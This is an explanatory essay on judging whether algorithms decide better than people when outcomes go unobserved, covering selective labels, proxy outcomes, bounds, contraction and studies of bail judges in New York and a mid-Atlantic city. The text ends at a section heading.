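# Comparing AI and human judgment when the right answer is rarely seen

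## Why it is hard to see who decides better

Statisticians, economists, physicians and computer scientists all study whether a computer system decides better than the people who now do the job, or helps those people decide better. The system may be a short scoring formula or a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. The obvious method is to give the people and the system the same cases, look up the right answers and count the mistakes. That method needs ground truth, the fact that would settle whether a decision was right, such as whether a released defendant returns to court. In bail, medicine, content moderation and military targeting, the ground truth is often missing, quite often because the decision itself prevents anyone from observing it.

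The question is older than AI. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies in 1954 that compared skilled practitioners with statistical formulas on matters from academic performance to parole violations, and the formulas consistently did better. A later survey, cited in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, found that formulas had a small but steady advantage, averaging 0.12 standard deviations. Some recent comparisons found no clear difference. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a model predicted with 67% accuracy whether patients would stop injuring themselves, and their therapists predicted it with 63% accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

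De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, accept that record but point out that the human decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome, a difficulty researchers tend to overlook. If a prisoner is denied parole, for example, no one can observe whether they would have violated it.

### Two outcomes, one of them visible

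A judge can release or detain a defendant who is waiting for her trial. Statisticians describe her situation with two potential outcomes, Y(0) if the judge releases her and Y(1) if the judge detains her. Each equals 1 if she fails to appear in court and 0 if she appears. In this framework, both values exist before the judge decides, but the decision reveals only one of them, and nobody ever sees the other. If the judge detains her, officers bring her to court, so nobody learns whether she would have come by herself.

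Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, judge a bail decision only by Y(0), the defendant's outcome if the judge is lenient. Leniency counts as right if the defendant would have behaved well after release, and wrong otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the right decision may also depend on the outcome if the judge is strict. A stricter decision prevents violations by people who would break the rules only if the judge were lenient, but not by people who would break them either way. Telling these two groups apart takes stronger assumptions than the researchers wanted to make.

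In practice, bail is also more complicated than a choice between release and jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge decides whether to set bail and at what amount, and the defendant then either pays it or does not. Setting bail is therefore not the same as detaining someone, though it can have that effect when the defendant cannot afford to pay.

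### Four ways the truth goes missing

Our defendant's case is an example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome from which an algorithm learns. Labels are selective when the outcome is recorded only for cases that an earlier decision-maker treated in one way, such as defendants whom a judge released. Chen, Li and Mao note in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) that the same thing happens when a lender refuses a loan or an employer turns down a candidate.

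A bail dataset records an outcome even for defendants who were detained, so it is easy to overlook that no one saw whether they would have returned to court if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) uses 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Defendants denied bail failed to appear 0.01% of the time, typically because they had escaped or died. Someone who took that rate at face value would conclude that these were the most dependable defendants in the system.

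Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of model under five treatments of the doubtful cases. The treatments were to take the recorded appearances at face value, count every detained defendant as a failure, drop the detained defendants, drop them but give extra weight to the kinds of released defendant whom judges seldom release, or fill in each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants. The treatment affected the models' predictions more than the kind of model did. The extra weighting, which was meant to correct for the dropped cases, had almost no effect. Each treatment rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with any data. But the first two are opposite extremes, and Steging and Zbiegień suggest that they could serve as bounds, the lowest and highest values a quantity could take given the observed outcomes and no assumptions about the missing ones.

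In other settings the outcome becomes known, but late. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. By then the family has been through two years of the county's action or inaction, and the county may well have replaced the model. Such problems usually occur together, and the hotline also has selective labels, since the outcome is recorded only for calls that a worker passed on for investigation.

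A third difficulty is that the recorded outcome may be only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome people care about. Courts want to know about crime but have data on arrests, and hospitals want to know who needs care but have data on who cost money. A model can get better at predicting the proxy while getting worse at predicting the real outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrest. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, that person has probably committed fewer offences and so is less likely to offend in future. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again, so the model assigns them a higher risk. Adding neighbourhood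 therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate crimes to show this, because court databases don't include unreported offences.

More data of the same kind will not expose a fault like this one. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be worrying about using it.

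Finally, people may disagree about what the truth is. For example, Guerdan and colleagues point out that whether raters call an online comment "toxic" depends on who they are, what context they see and how the instructions describe the task. Deleting a comment does not change or hide how toxic it is, so researchers can collect opinions on deleted and surviving comments alike. But they have no single answer to score judgments against. Researchers in this position use a reference standard in place of ground truth, such as a biopsy, a follow-up period or, for photographs of the eye, the verdict of a panel of experts.

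### Counting mistakes, and weighing them

If Y(0) were known for everybody, each decision would fall into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. The words "positive" and "negative" come from medical testing, where a positive result means the feared condition is present.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Would return to court | True negative | False positive (needless detention) |
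| Would fail to appear | False negative (missed risk) | True positive |

Two decision-makers can make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds, so comparing them requires deciding how bad each kind is. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative at 1 and express the loss from a false positive relative to it. This number is the loss ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a needless detention is as bad as a missed court date, and a ratio of 2 means that it is twice as bad. The ratio is a judgment about what matters, so it cannot be calculated from data.

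With real records, a researcher can fill in the left-hand column of the table but only the total of the right-hand column, because a detained defendant who would have come back looks the same as one who would have fled. False negatives can therefore be counted, and are sometimes reported in newspapers, but false positives cannot be counted. The two errors also tend to hurt different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a bad loan hurts the lender and a wrongly refused one mostly hurts the applicant.

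### Why released defendants are a misleading test

De-Arteaga and colleagues explain why we can't assume that an algorithm does about as well on other defendants as on the released ones, whose outcomes are on file. An algorithm that learns from released defendants estimates how likely a person with a given record is to fail *given that a judge has already looked at the case and thought release safe*, rather than how likely anyone with that record is to fail. In symbols, the data give P(Y(0) = 1 | X, released), where X is everything in the file, but the quantity of interest is P(Y(0) = 1 | X).

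Released and detained defendants with the same file would miss court at the same rate if the judge knew nothing beyond the file. But the judge usually has private information, meaning information that is available to the human decision-maker but not to the algorithm or in the dataset. Suppose that many defendants share the same age, charge and criminal record, and that the judge releases those who come to the hearing with a relative who promises to get them to court. The released defendants might miss court 10% of the time, while the detained ones might have missed it 40% of the time if released. An algorithm trained only on the released defendants will assign a 10% risk to everyone with that record, and that estimate will look accurate when tested on released defendants.

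A larger sample does not help. Chen and colleagues show that as the data grow, the measured error rate approaches the true rate among labelled cases, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population. Some groups of people have no labels at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if they are charged with murder. Any prediction an algorithm makes about them is extrapolated from other people.

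### A worked example

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 (10%) fail to appear. An algorithm later run on the same files would also have released 700 defendants. The judge released 600 of these, and 45 of them fail to appear. The judge detained the other 100, so the records don't show how many of them would have failed to appear.

Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have come back. The algorithm's 700 releases would include 45 failures (6.4%) if all of them had, and 145 (20.7%) if none had. The judge's failure rate of 10% lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from the records alone who decides better. The algorithm has the lower failure rate only if fewer than 25 of the 100 would have failed to come back.

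The number 25 comes from the 100 people whom the judge released and the algorithm would have detained. Of these, 25 failed (the judge's 70 failures less the 45 in the overlap). Since the judge and the algorithm agree on everyone else, the comparison is between this group and the 100 people whom the judge detained and the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows how many of those would have failed. Someone who trusts the algorithm will say that they looked, on paper, much like the 600 in the overlap, of whom only 7.5% failed. A defender of the judge will answer that she had reasons to detain these particular people, some of which were not on paper. Both are guesses about private information, and much of the research on bail tries to replace such guesses with evidence.

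D'Amour shows that the width of the bounds comes entirely from this ambiguous set, the cases that the human refused and the AI would accept. If the algorithm disagreed with the judge about 10 such people instead of 100, the gap between the best and worst case would shrink from 14.3 percentage points to 1.4. So bounds can be quite informative when an algorithm mostly agrees with the people it might replace, but not very informative when it would decide very differently.

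D'Amour ran into an asymmetry as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the AI was stricter than the loan officers, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid. Where it was more generous, there had been no loan and so no repayment record. The same holds for bail. Suppose the algorithm would release only the 600 people in the overlap. Every outcome needed for the comparison is then on file. The algorithm avoids 25 failures and detains 75 people who returned to court. Whether that is an improvement depends on the loss ratio. At a ratio of one third, the 75 needless detentions are as bad as the 25 failures, and anyone who thinks a needless detention is worse than that should prefer the judge. (The ratio could not change which side did better in the original example, because when both sides release the same number of people, the side with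 fewer failures also has fewer needless detentions.) Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues built their method, contraction, on this asymmetry. It starts from the cases that the most lenient judges released and lets the algorithm only detain more people.

All of this assumes that a person keeps making the decisions. Once a model takes over, its decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, and the population may change in response, as when applicants rearrange their finances to get a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that a lender who keeps retraining a model only on accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the model that complete data would have produced, even if the population does not react. Their remedy is to assume the worst, within limits, about the people the model rejected. In a simulated lending market,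 this came closest to the full-data solution. But the limits depend on how sharply repayment differs between similar applicants, which cannot be learned from accepted applicants alone.

### Better than whom, and with whose help

Even with perfect records, the claim that an algorithm is "better than people" would be incomplete without specifying which people and how much time they had for each case. Judges vary in their release rate (the share of defendants they release), and an algorithm may beat the harshest judge in a courthouse without beating the average one. The Allegheny hotline takes more than 15,000 calls a year, and an algorithm that beats a worker who has to move on to the next call may not beat a specialist with an afternoon for each file.

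The comparison also depends on what information the people have. Meehl gave his statistical models the same cues as the human forecasters, which is a fair test of who combines facts better but a poor guide to practice if the people normally gather facts of their own. Steging and Zbiegień mention that judges typically have bail reports containing far more than the Pennsylvania dataset, and Guerdan and colleagues describe social workers who rely on what they heard over the telephone. Models can also use information that people lack, when an organisation's rules or the volume of data keep people from it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* adds that many of the older reviews pooled finance, medicine, psychology and education, so it is hard to know what their averages imply for any one clinic.

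People may also have goals that the comparison doesn't measure. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) warn that a judge may care about racial inequities or violent crime, while the algorithm predicts a single overall risk. A judge who does worse than the algorithm on that measure could still be doing fairly well by her own standards.

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish three decision systems: human-alone, AI-alone, and human-with-AI, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. Advice from an accurate AI does not always improve a person's decisions, because the person may ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses earlier experiments on matching photographs of faces, in which people with AI assistance never surpassed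 the accuracy of the AI alone. This could be an argument for AI-alone in face matching, where the right answer is known, but it is weak evidence about bail decisions, where the person may have information that the AI lacks.

The two questions also call for different studies. A researcher can run an AI on old case files to see what it would have recommended, so a study of AI-alone can use existing records, and its main problem is the missing outcomes. But a judge who has decided a case with the AI's advice cannot decide it again as if she had never seen that advice. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers have to provide it in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare the two groups.

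## Bail in New York City: using strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used old court records to test whether an algorithm would make better decisions than New York City's judges about which defendants to release before trial. Their study appeared as a working paper in 2017 and as a journal article in 2018, with almost the same main figures. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of luck. Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released, and the researchers used this luck to work around some of those missing outcomes.

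### The records and the algorithm

The city's data cover 1,460,462 arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. In about half of them, no judge had to decide on release, for example because the police had issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these for a final check and based the working paper on the rest. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court.

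New York was one of a few states that asked judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, not the danger to the public. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained their algorithm to predict failures to appear. They call these failures "crime" for convenience, so their finding that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter means that a quarter fewer defendants would miss court.

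The algorithm consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives each resulting group a predicted risk. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm's inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record, past failures to appear and age, but not race. The judges had all of these inputs. They also had other information, including details of every charge rather than only the most serious one, and they could see the defendant. In addition, they had a recommendation from a six-question checklist, which asked, for example, whether the defendant had a telephone, a local address or a job. The algorithm was therefore compared with judges who already had some statistical help.

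Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who returned to court, the algorithm assigns a higher risk to the one who failed to appear about 71% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this figure isn't enough to establish whether the algorithm would make better decisions, though machine learning researchers often stop there. The answer also depends on how well judges already decide. A poor algorithm could improve on judges who released people by tossing a coin, but even a very accurate one could not improve on judges who already sorted defendants perfectly.

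### Too tolerant, or mistaken about who is risky?

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Outcomes are known for those released, and 56.3% of them failed to appear in court. If the judges knew something reassuring about these defendants that was not in the file, it did not make them low-risk.

This is not necessarily a mistake. A judge may think jail is so harmful that she should detain only people who are even more likely to miss court than these defendants. To rule that out, we would need to know how risky the detained defendants were, which nobody observed.

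Differences in strictness between judges help us estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two judges hear similar defendants, and one releases 90% while the other releases 80%. The defendants whom only the stricter judge would jail have counterparts among those the lenient judge released, and we know what those counterparts did.

For this to work, the two judges must have similar defendants. New York did not assign cases by lottery, but the defendants who came to a given courthouse on one Monday in February 2009 looked much like those who came on another Monday that month, whichever judge was sitting. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups that had at least five judges. The average group had 909 cases and about 13 judges. Within each group, they ranked the judges by release rate and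 divided them into fifths. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61%.

They then checked whether cases had been assigned to judges as if at random. From the recorded facts, they calculated how likely each defendant was to miss court, and compared the averages for lenient and strict judges. The differences were no larger than those they got by shuffling the cases at random a thousand times. This suggests that the judges' defendants were alike on the recorded facts, though they could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

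### Contraction, step by step

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare the algorithm with the stricter judges. Suppose that a lenient and a strict judge each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented four failures.

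To compare the algorithm with the strict judge, we rank the 90 people the lenient judge released by predicted risk and use the algorithm to choose the ten riskiest to detain, leaving 80. We know whether each of the 90 failed to appear, so we can count the failures among those 80. If seven of the ten riskiest failed to appear, 11 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 14.

We can also stop adding detentions once the algorithm matches the strict judge's 14 failures to appear. If four of the five riskiest people failed to appear, the algorithm needs five extra detentions to do this, while the strict judge needed ten.

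| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm, matching the strict judge's releases | 80 | 11 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm, matching the strict judge's failures | 85 | 14 |

We never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the ten people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail throughout. This also means that contraction tests a lenient judge's decisions followed by the algorithm's, rather than the algorithm alone, so the judge may deserve some of the credit.

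### What the stricter judges achieved

Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison with each of the four stricter fifths of judges. The extra detentions are in percentage points, and the fall in failures is relative to the most lenient fifth.

| Judges | Extra detentions | Fall in failures | Extra detentions the algorithm needs for the same fall | Fall if the algorithm makes as many extra detentions |
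|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 2.8 | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 6.8 | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 11.2 | 49.8% |
| Average | 13.0 | 18.7% | 6.3 | 32.9% |

On average, the stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of all defendants and reduced failures by 18.7%. Detaining people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3% of defendants, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing an extra 13.0%.

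Jailing more defendants prevents some failures even if they are chosen at random. The most lenient judges released 82.9% of defendants. Jailing another 13.0% of all defendants, picked at random from those released, would prevent about 15.7% of the failures (13.0/82.9). The judges' 18.7% reduction is only slightly better.

The reason seems to be that stricter judges detain extra people at many levels of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. The second fifth of judges could have found all its extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. The others were spread across the rest of the range, including people with a low predicted risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges rank defendants as the algorithm does and are merely more tolerant of risk.

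### What contraction takes for granted

Contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that would release a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judges do (82.9% in New York), because the outcomes beyond that point are missing. Other researchers have tried to get past this limit by extrapolating to an imagined judge who releases everyone. The limit matters because reformers often want judges to release more people. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), for example, uses New York's bail judges to study a rule under which the stricter 90% would have to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. The judges would still choose whom to release, so predicting the rule's effect requires an assumption about how they would choose.

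The method also requires judges to have comparable caseloads. If the strict judges in the example had been given more difficult defendants, their 14 failures would be weak evidence about their judgment. The New York study has a subtler version of this problem. A judge had about 70 cases in an average group, and the researchers measured her leniency from those same cases, so she could look lenient partly because she happened to get easy defendants. The shuffling test shows no sign that this mattered much.

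A more troubling possibility is that lenient judges are unusually good at using private information. Suppose that young defendants with a certain trait nearly always miss court, and that the trait is visible only in the courtroom. Only the lenient judges notice it, and they detain everyone who has it. The algorithm then starts from a pool that excludes these defendants, so it beats the strict judges partly because of the lenient judges' decisions.

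Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that in this case the defendants released by lenient judges would be safer than their files suggest. An algorithm trained only on those defendants should therefore underestimate how often defendants released by strict judges fail. They trained such an algorithm, and its predictions were about right for all four stricter fifths of judges, at every level of risk. So defendants with similar files failed at about the same rate, whether a lenient or a strict judge had released them.

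The test is good but not conclusive. Strict judges detain more people, so if private information helps them, the people they release should be somewhat safer than the file suggests. That could offset any special skill lenient judges have, but it would be quite a coincidence if it did so at every level of risk. The researchers also looked at judges who were more lenient in some months or courthouses than in others, and again found no sign that private information was helping them.

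### Re-ranking everyone

A court would be unlikely to want an algorithm only for jailing more people, so Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk. It detains the riskiest, including some whom the judges released, and releases the rest, including some whom the judges jailed. The study's most quoted numbers come from this simulation. With the same number of people in jail, 24.7% fewer defendants would fail to appear. With the same number of failures to appear, the city could jail 42% fewer people (41.9% in the 2018 article). In the simulation, the algorithm did better than each of the 25 busiest judges.

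These figures have a different baseline from the ones from contraction. The 24.7% fall is relative to all judges as they are, while contraction's 32.9% fall is relative to the most lenient judges. To compare the two methods, we can compare the algorithm with the stricter judges at the same release rate. Based on the averages in the table, it would leave 67.1 failures for every 81.3 of theirs, or about 17% fewer. Contraction therefore gives a smaller gain than 24.7%, and it has better evidence behind it.

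Re-ranking needs a stronger assumption because it releases people whose outcomes nobody saw. The researchers imputed these outcomes by giving each defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar files. This is too optimistic if judges make good use of information that isn't in the files, since released defendants are then safer than jailed ones with the same file. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such estimates may be "badly biased" in bail decisions for this reason.

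Kleinberg and colleagues have two replies. One is that most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are known. The other is a worst-case calculation, which assumes that the most lenient judges make perfect detention decisions, so that everyone they would detain is certain to fail. They report that re-ranking would still reduce failures by 14.4%, or the number of people in jail by 18.5%. But the failure and jailing rates printed next to these percentages in the working paper imply smaller gains, of about 7% and 11%. The algorithm still does better than the judges on either set of figures, but on the smaller ones most of its advantage depends on what we believe about the people who were detained.

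The researchers repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, this time also counting re-arrests as failures. The simulated algorithm reduced failures by 18.8% with the same jailing rate, or jailing by 24.5% with the same failure rate. Because the data don't identify the judges, the researchers couldn't use contraction and relied on imputation alone.

All of these simulations also assume that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations. We can't tell from the records whether they would, so finding out takes an experiment like the one in Dane County, Wisconsin.

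### The predicted judge

The algorithm beat the judges even though they could see everything in the courtroom. To test whether what judges see there helps them at all, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model on the same files to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant. This model, which they call the predicted judge, never uses any data on who came back to court, so it can only have learned about risk from the judges' own decisions.

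The researchers also applied contraction to the predicted judge, first jailing the released defendants whom judges would usually jail. The real judges did worse than this imitation, though they should have done better if their departures from their usual pattern reflected useful private information. To match the stricter judges' results, the predicted judge needed to raise the jailing rate by an average of 9.7 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for the real judges. With the same amount of jailing, it would have reduced failures by 24.4%, compared with their 18.7%. Making judges consistent would thus bring somewhere between two fifths and a half of the algorithm's gain.

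Part of the model's advantage might come from training on many judges, which averages out their individual errors. So the researchers also built separate models of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and each of these models also outperformed the actual decisions.

I wouldn't conclude from this that private information is worthless. The experiment lumps together everything that makes a judge depart from her pattern, including a relative who promises to bring the defendant to court, the defendant's clothes, and the judge's mood that morning. It shows that these things together do more harm than good, but it can't separate the useful ones from the rest. A judge who used only the useful ones might well beat both models.

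### What else judges might want

So far the only measure of a good decision has been whether people came back to court. If judges also care about other things, they may be giving up some accuracy on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law restricts what judges may consider. They say they could not have drawn the same conclusion about sentencing, where a judge must also consider remorse, deterrence and what the offender deserves.

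A New York judge may still worry about violence, whatever the law says. The researchers estimated that re-ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also reduce re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three offences would reduce re-arrests for them by 57.3%, and would still do slightly better than the judges on failures to appear.

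The algorithm could also worsen racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed, and would make up 90.1% under the algorithm. When the researchers prevented the algorithm from jailing more people from either group than the judges had, failures still fell by 24.6%. When they required each group's share of the jail population to equal its share of all defendants, which reduced the combined share to 82%, failures fell by 23.0%. The algorithm could therefore avoid worsening the disparity, or even reduce it, while losing little accuracy. But these checks all use the re-ranking simulation, so they depend on imputed outcomes.

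The data don't cover defendants' jobs or families. A judge may be reluctant to jail someone who would lose her job or who has small children at home, even if she is likely to miss a hearing. This affects the predicted judge too, because what looks like noise in that experiment may partly be mercy. The researchers' evidence on this point is indirect. A 1981 experiment in Philadelphia gave guidelines based on predicted risk to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges' decisions then agreed with the guidelines more often, which Kleinberg and colleagues take as a sign that the judges hadn't already been deciding as they wished. They may be right, but people also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

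### Mistakes that no preference can excuse

Critics could keep proposing further goals, and researchers could keep checking them one by one. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead asks whether any set of preferences and any private information would make a judge's decisions sensible. If not, she is making what he calls a systematic prediction mistake.

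The test allows each judge to have her own loss ratio, so she may consider a needless detention a minor matter or a disaster. Her ratio may also differ between kinds of people, for instance because she is more lenient towards the young, and she may have any private information. The test assumes only that she has accurate beliefs about how risk varies with the facts in the file, and that she decides in line with her beliefs and preferences.

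Rambachan (2022), an earlier draft of the article, proves that two further assumptions are necessary, because without them every pattern of decisions has an excuse:

- Some of the recorded facts must affect only how risky the judge thinks a defendant is, and not how much she minds each kind of error. Otherwise she might just happen to hate jailing people with exactly three previous arrests.
- There must be some limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Otherwise her private information might have been perfect, and everyone she jailed might have been certain to flee.

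The limit again comes from the lenient judges. Take defendants of the same race and age group who all have a low predicted risk. Suppose lenient judges release 95 out of 100 and see 5 failures. The 5 people they detained might all have failed too, so releasing everyone would lead to at most 10 failures per 100. Suppose our judge, who hears similar people, releases 80 out of 100 and sees 4 failures. Then at most 6 of the 20 people she detained, or 30%, would have failed.

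She releases some defendants of the same race and age group with a high predicted risk, and 45% of those she releases fail to appear. These decisions are inconsistent with her own standards. If she jailed everyone whose risk, as she saw it, was above some threshold, the people she jailed would be at least as risky on average as the people she released. But at most 30% of the jailed group would have failed to appear, compared with 45% of the released group. She could have done better by jailing some of the released group in place of some of the jailed group, whatever her loss ratio for such defendants and whatever she saw in the courtroom.

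In general, a judge passes if the following holds among all defendants whom her preferences treat alike:

highest P(Y(0) = 1 | released, risk group) ≤ lowest upper bound on P(Y(0) = 1 | detained, risk group)

Here Y(0) = 1 means, as before, that the defendant fails to appear if released.

### One judge in five, at least

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and separately tested each of the 25 judges who heard the most cases. About half the judges failed at the 5% significance level. With 25 tests, some judges will fail by chance. After a correction for this, between 20% and 32% still failed, depending on which characteristics the test allowed to affect the judges' preferences. The 20% figure allows for both race and age.

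The claim that "at least 20%" of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from this test and refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. The figure is a minimum because a judge can make many mistakes and still pass if some conceivable private information would justify the decisions. When Rambachan and Ludwig also counted re-arrests as failures, at least 64% of the judges failed the test.

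The judges who failed treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes were all in the two lowest and two highest of the ten risk groups, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed in the middle of the range. Kleinberg and colleagues had likewise found that judges were least consistent about high-risk defendants, which is perhaps surprising, since extreme cases might seem easiest.

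Rambachan argues that the earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges and so had to assume that they all had the same preferences and the same private information, and that those preferences did not vary with the defendant. His test doesn't need these assumptions. But it uses the same New York data, so it is a more careful look at that evidence and not a replication.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that a judge may fail the test either because her predictions are wrong or because the researchers were wrong about her preferences. Family circumstances can again cause this problem. If having small children makes a defendant more likely to miss court and also makes the judge more reluctant to jail her, the judge can fail the test without misjudging the risk.

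### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Even if some judges make such mistakes, an algorithm should not necessarily take over their work. Rambachan compared two ways of using an algorithm and scored each by a weighted average of failures to appear and detentions. Since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, he compared the worst plausible score for the algorithm with the worst plausible score for the judges.

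If the algorithm takes over only the decisions at the two ends of the risk range, where the mistakes occur, the result is never worse than leaving every decision to the judges, and is up to 20% better. If it takes over all the decisions, the result depends on how much weight one gives to a needless detention. For some weights, it is up to 25% worse than the judges' decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig found that for a broad middle range of weights, full automation did not improve even on the judges who had failed the test.

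One possible explanation is that private information is useful in the middle of the range, where the file isn't decisive, and the algorithm doesn't use it. Another is that worst-case scoring penalizes any policy that releases people whom judges used to detain. These explanations are hard to distinguish with the data. The data also don't show what would happen today, because all of these cases predate New York's substantial changes to its bail law in 2019.

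## Judges who overrule an algorithm: estimating the missing outcomes

Contraction can't test an algorithm that is more lenient than the most lenient judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, instead estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who release nearly everyone. They studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improve on a risk score when they overrule it. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a later version in 2025, and its abstract gives the same main results.

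The study covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's scoring tool adds up points for facts such as past arrests and pending charges, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges jailed 12% of the people the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed. The study counts missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends as misconduct.

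Judges usually decided before the hearing, in which the defendant appeared by video for less than five minutes. They relied on a written report with the score and facts the score did not include, such as homelessness or the details of the charge. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges knew.

### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she ranks defendants' risk differently. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm also releases 80%, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however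 strict she is.

The quantity of interest is

P(Y(0) = 1 | judge releases) − P(Y(0) = 1 | score ≤ s)

where s is the cutoff at which the algorithm releases as many people as she does, and Y(0) = 1 now means that the defendant commits misconduct if released. A positive difference means that the judge does worse. Her own misconduct rate is on record. The algorithm's is not, because judges jailed some of the people with scores at or below s.

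### Extending the line

As in New York, defendants on a given shift are assigned to judges largely by chance, so all judges should see low-scoring defendants of about the same average risk. If some judge released all of them, we could measure that risk from her records. If no judge is that lenient, we can estimate it by plotting each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extending the line to a release rate of 100%.

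Suppose that 80% of all defendants score at or below some cutoff, and that three judges treat this group as follows.

| Judge | Share of the group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 11% |
| C | 90% | 13% |

Extending the best straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.3% for an algorithm that releases the whole group. But the points bend upwards, and a quadratic curve through them gives 16%. A fourth judge releases 80% of all her defendants, and 15% of those she releases commit misconduct. She does worse than the algorithm if the straight line is right, but better if the curve is right. We can't tell from the records which shape is right, because none of the three judges released the whole group.

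A more cautious method is to follow the line only as far as the most lenient judge, C, who releases 90% of the group. At that release rate, the line gives a misconduct rate of 12.8%. The remaining 10% might all have behaved well or all have committed misconduct if released, so the misconduct rate for the whole group lies between about 12% and 22%. These bounds are too wide to tell whether the fourth judge beats the algorithm.

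The bounds are much tighter in the real data because, at the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everybody. Using this method, Angelova and colleagues found that between 87% and 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm. When they ignored the differences between judges and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges do worse than the score

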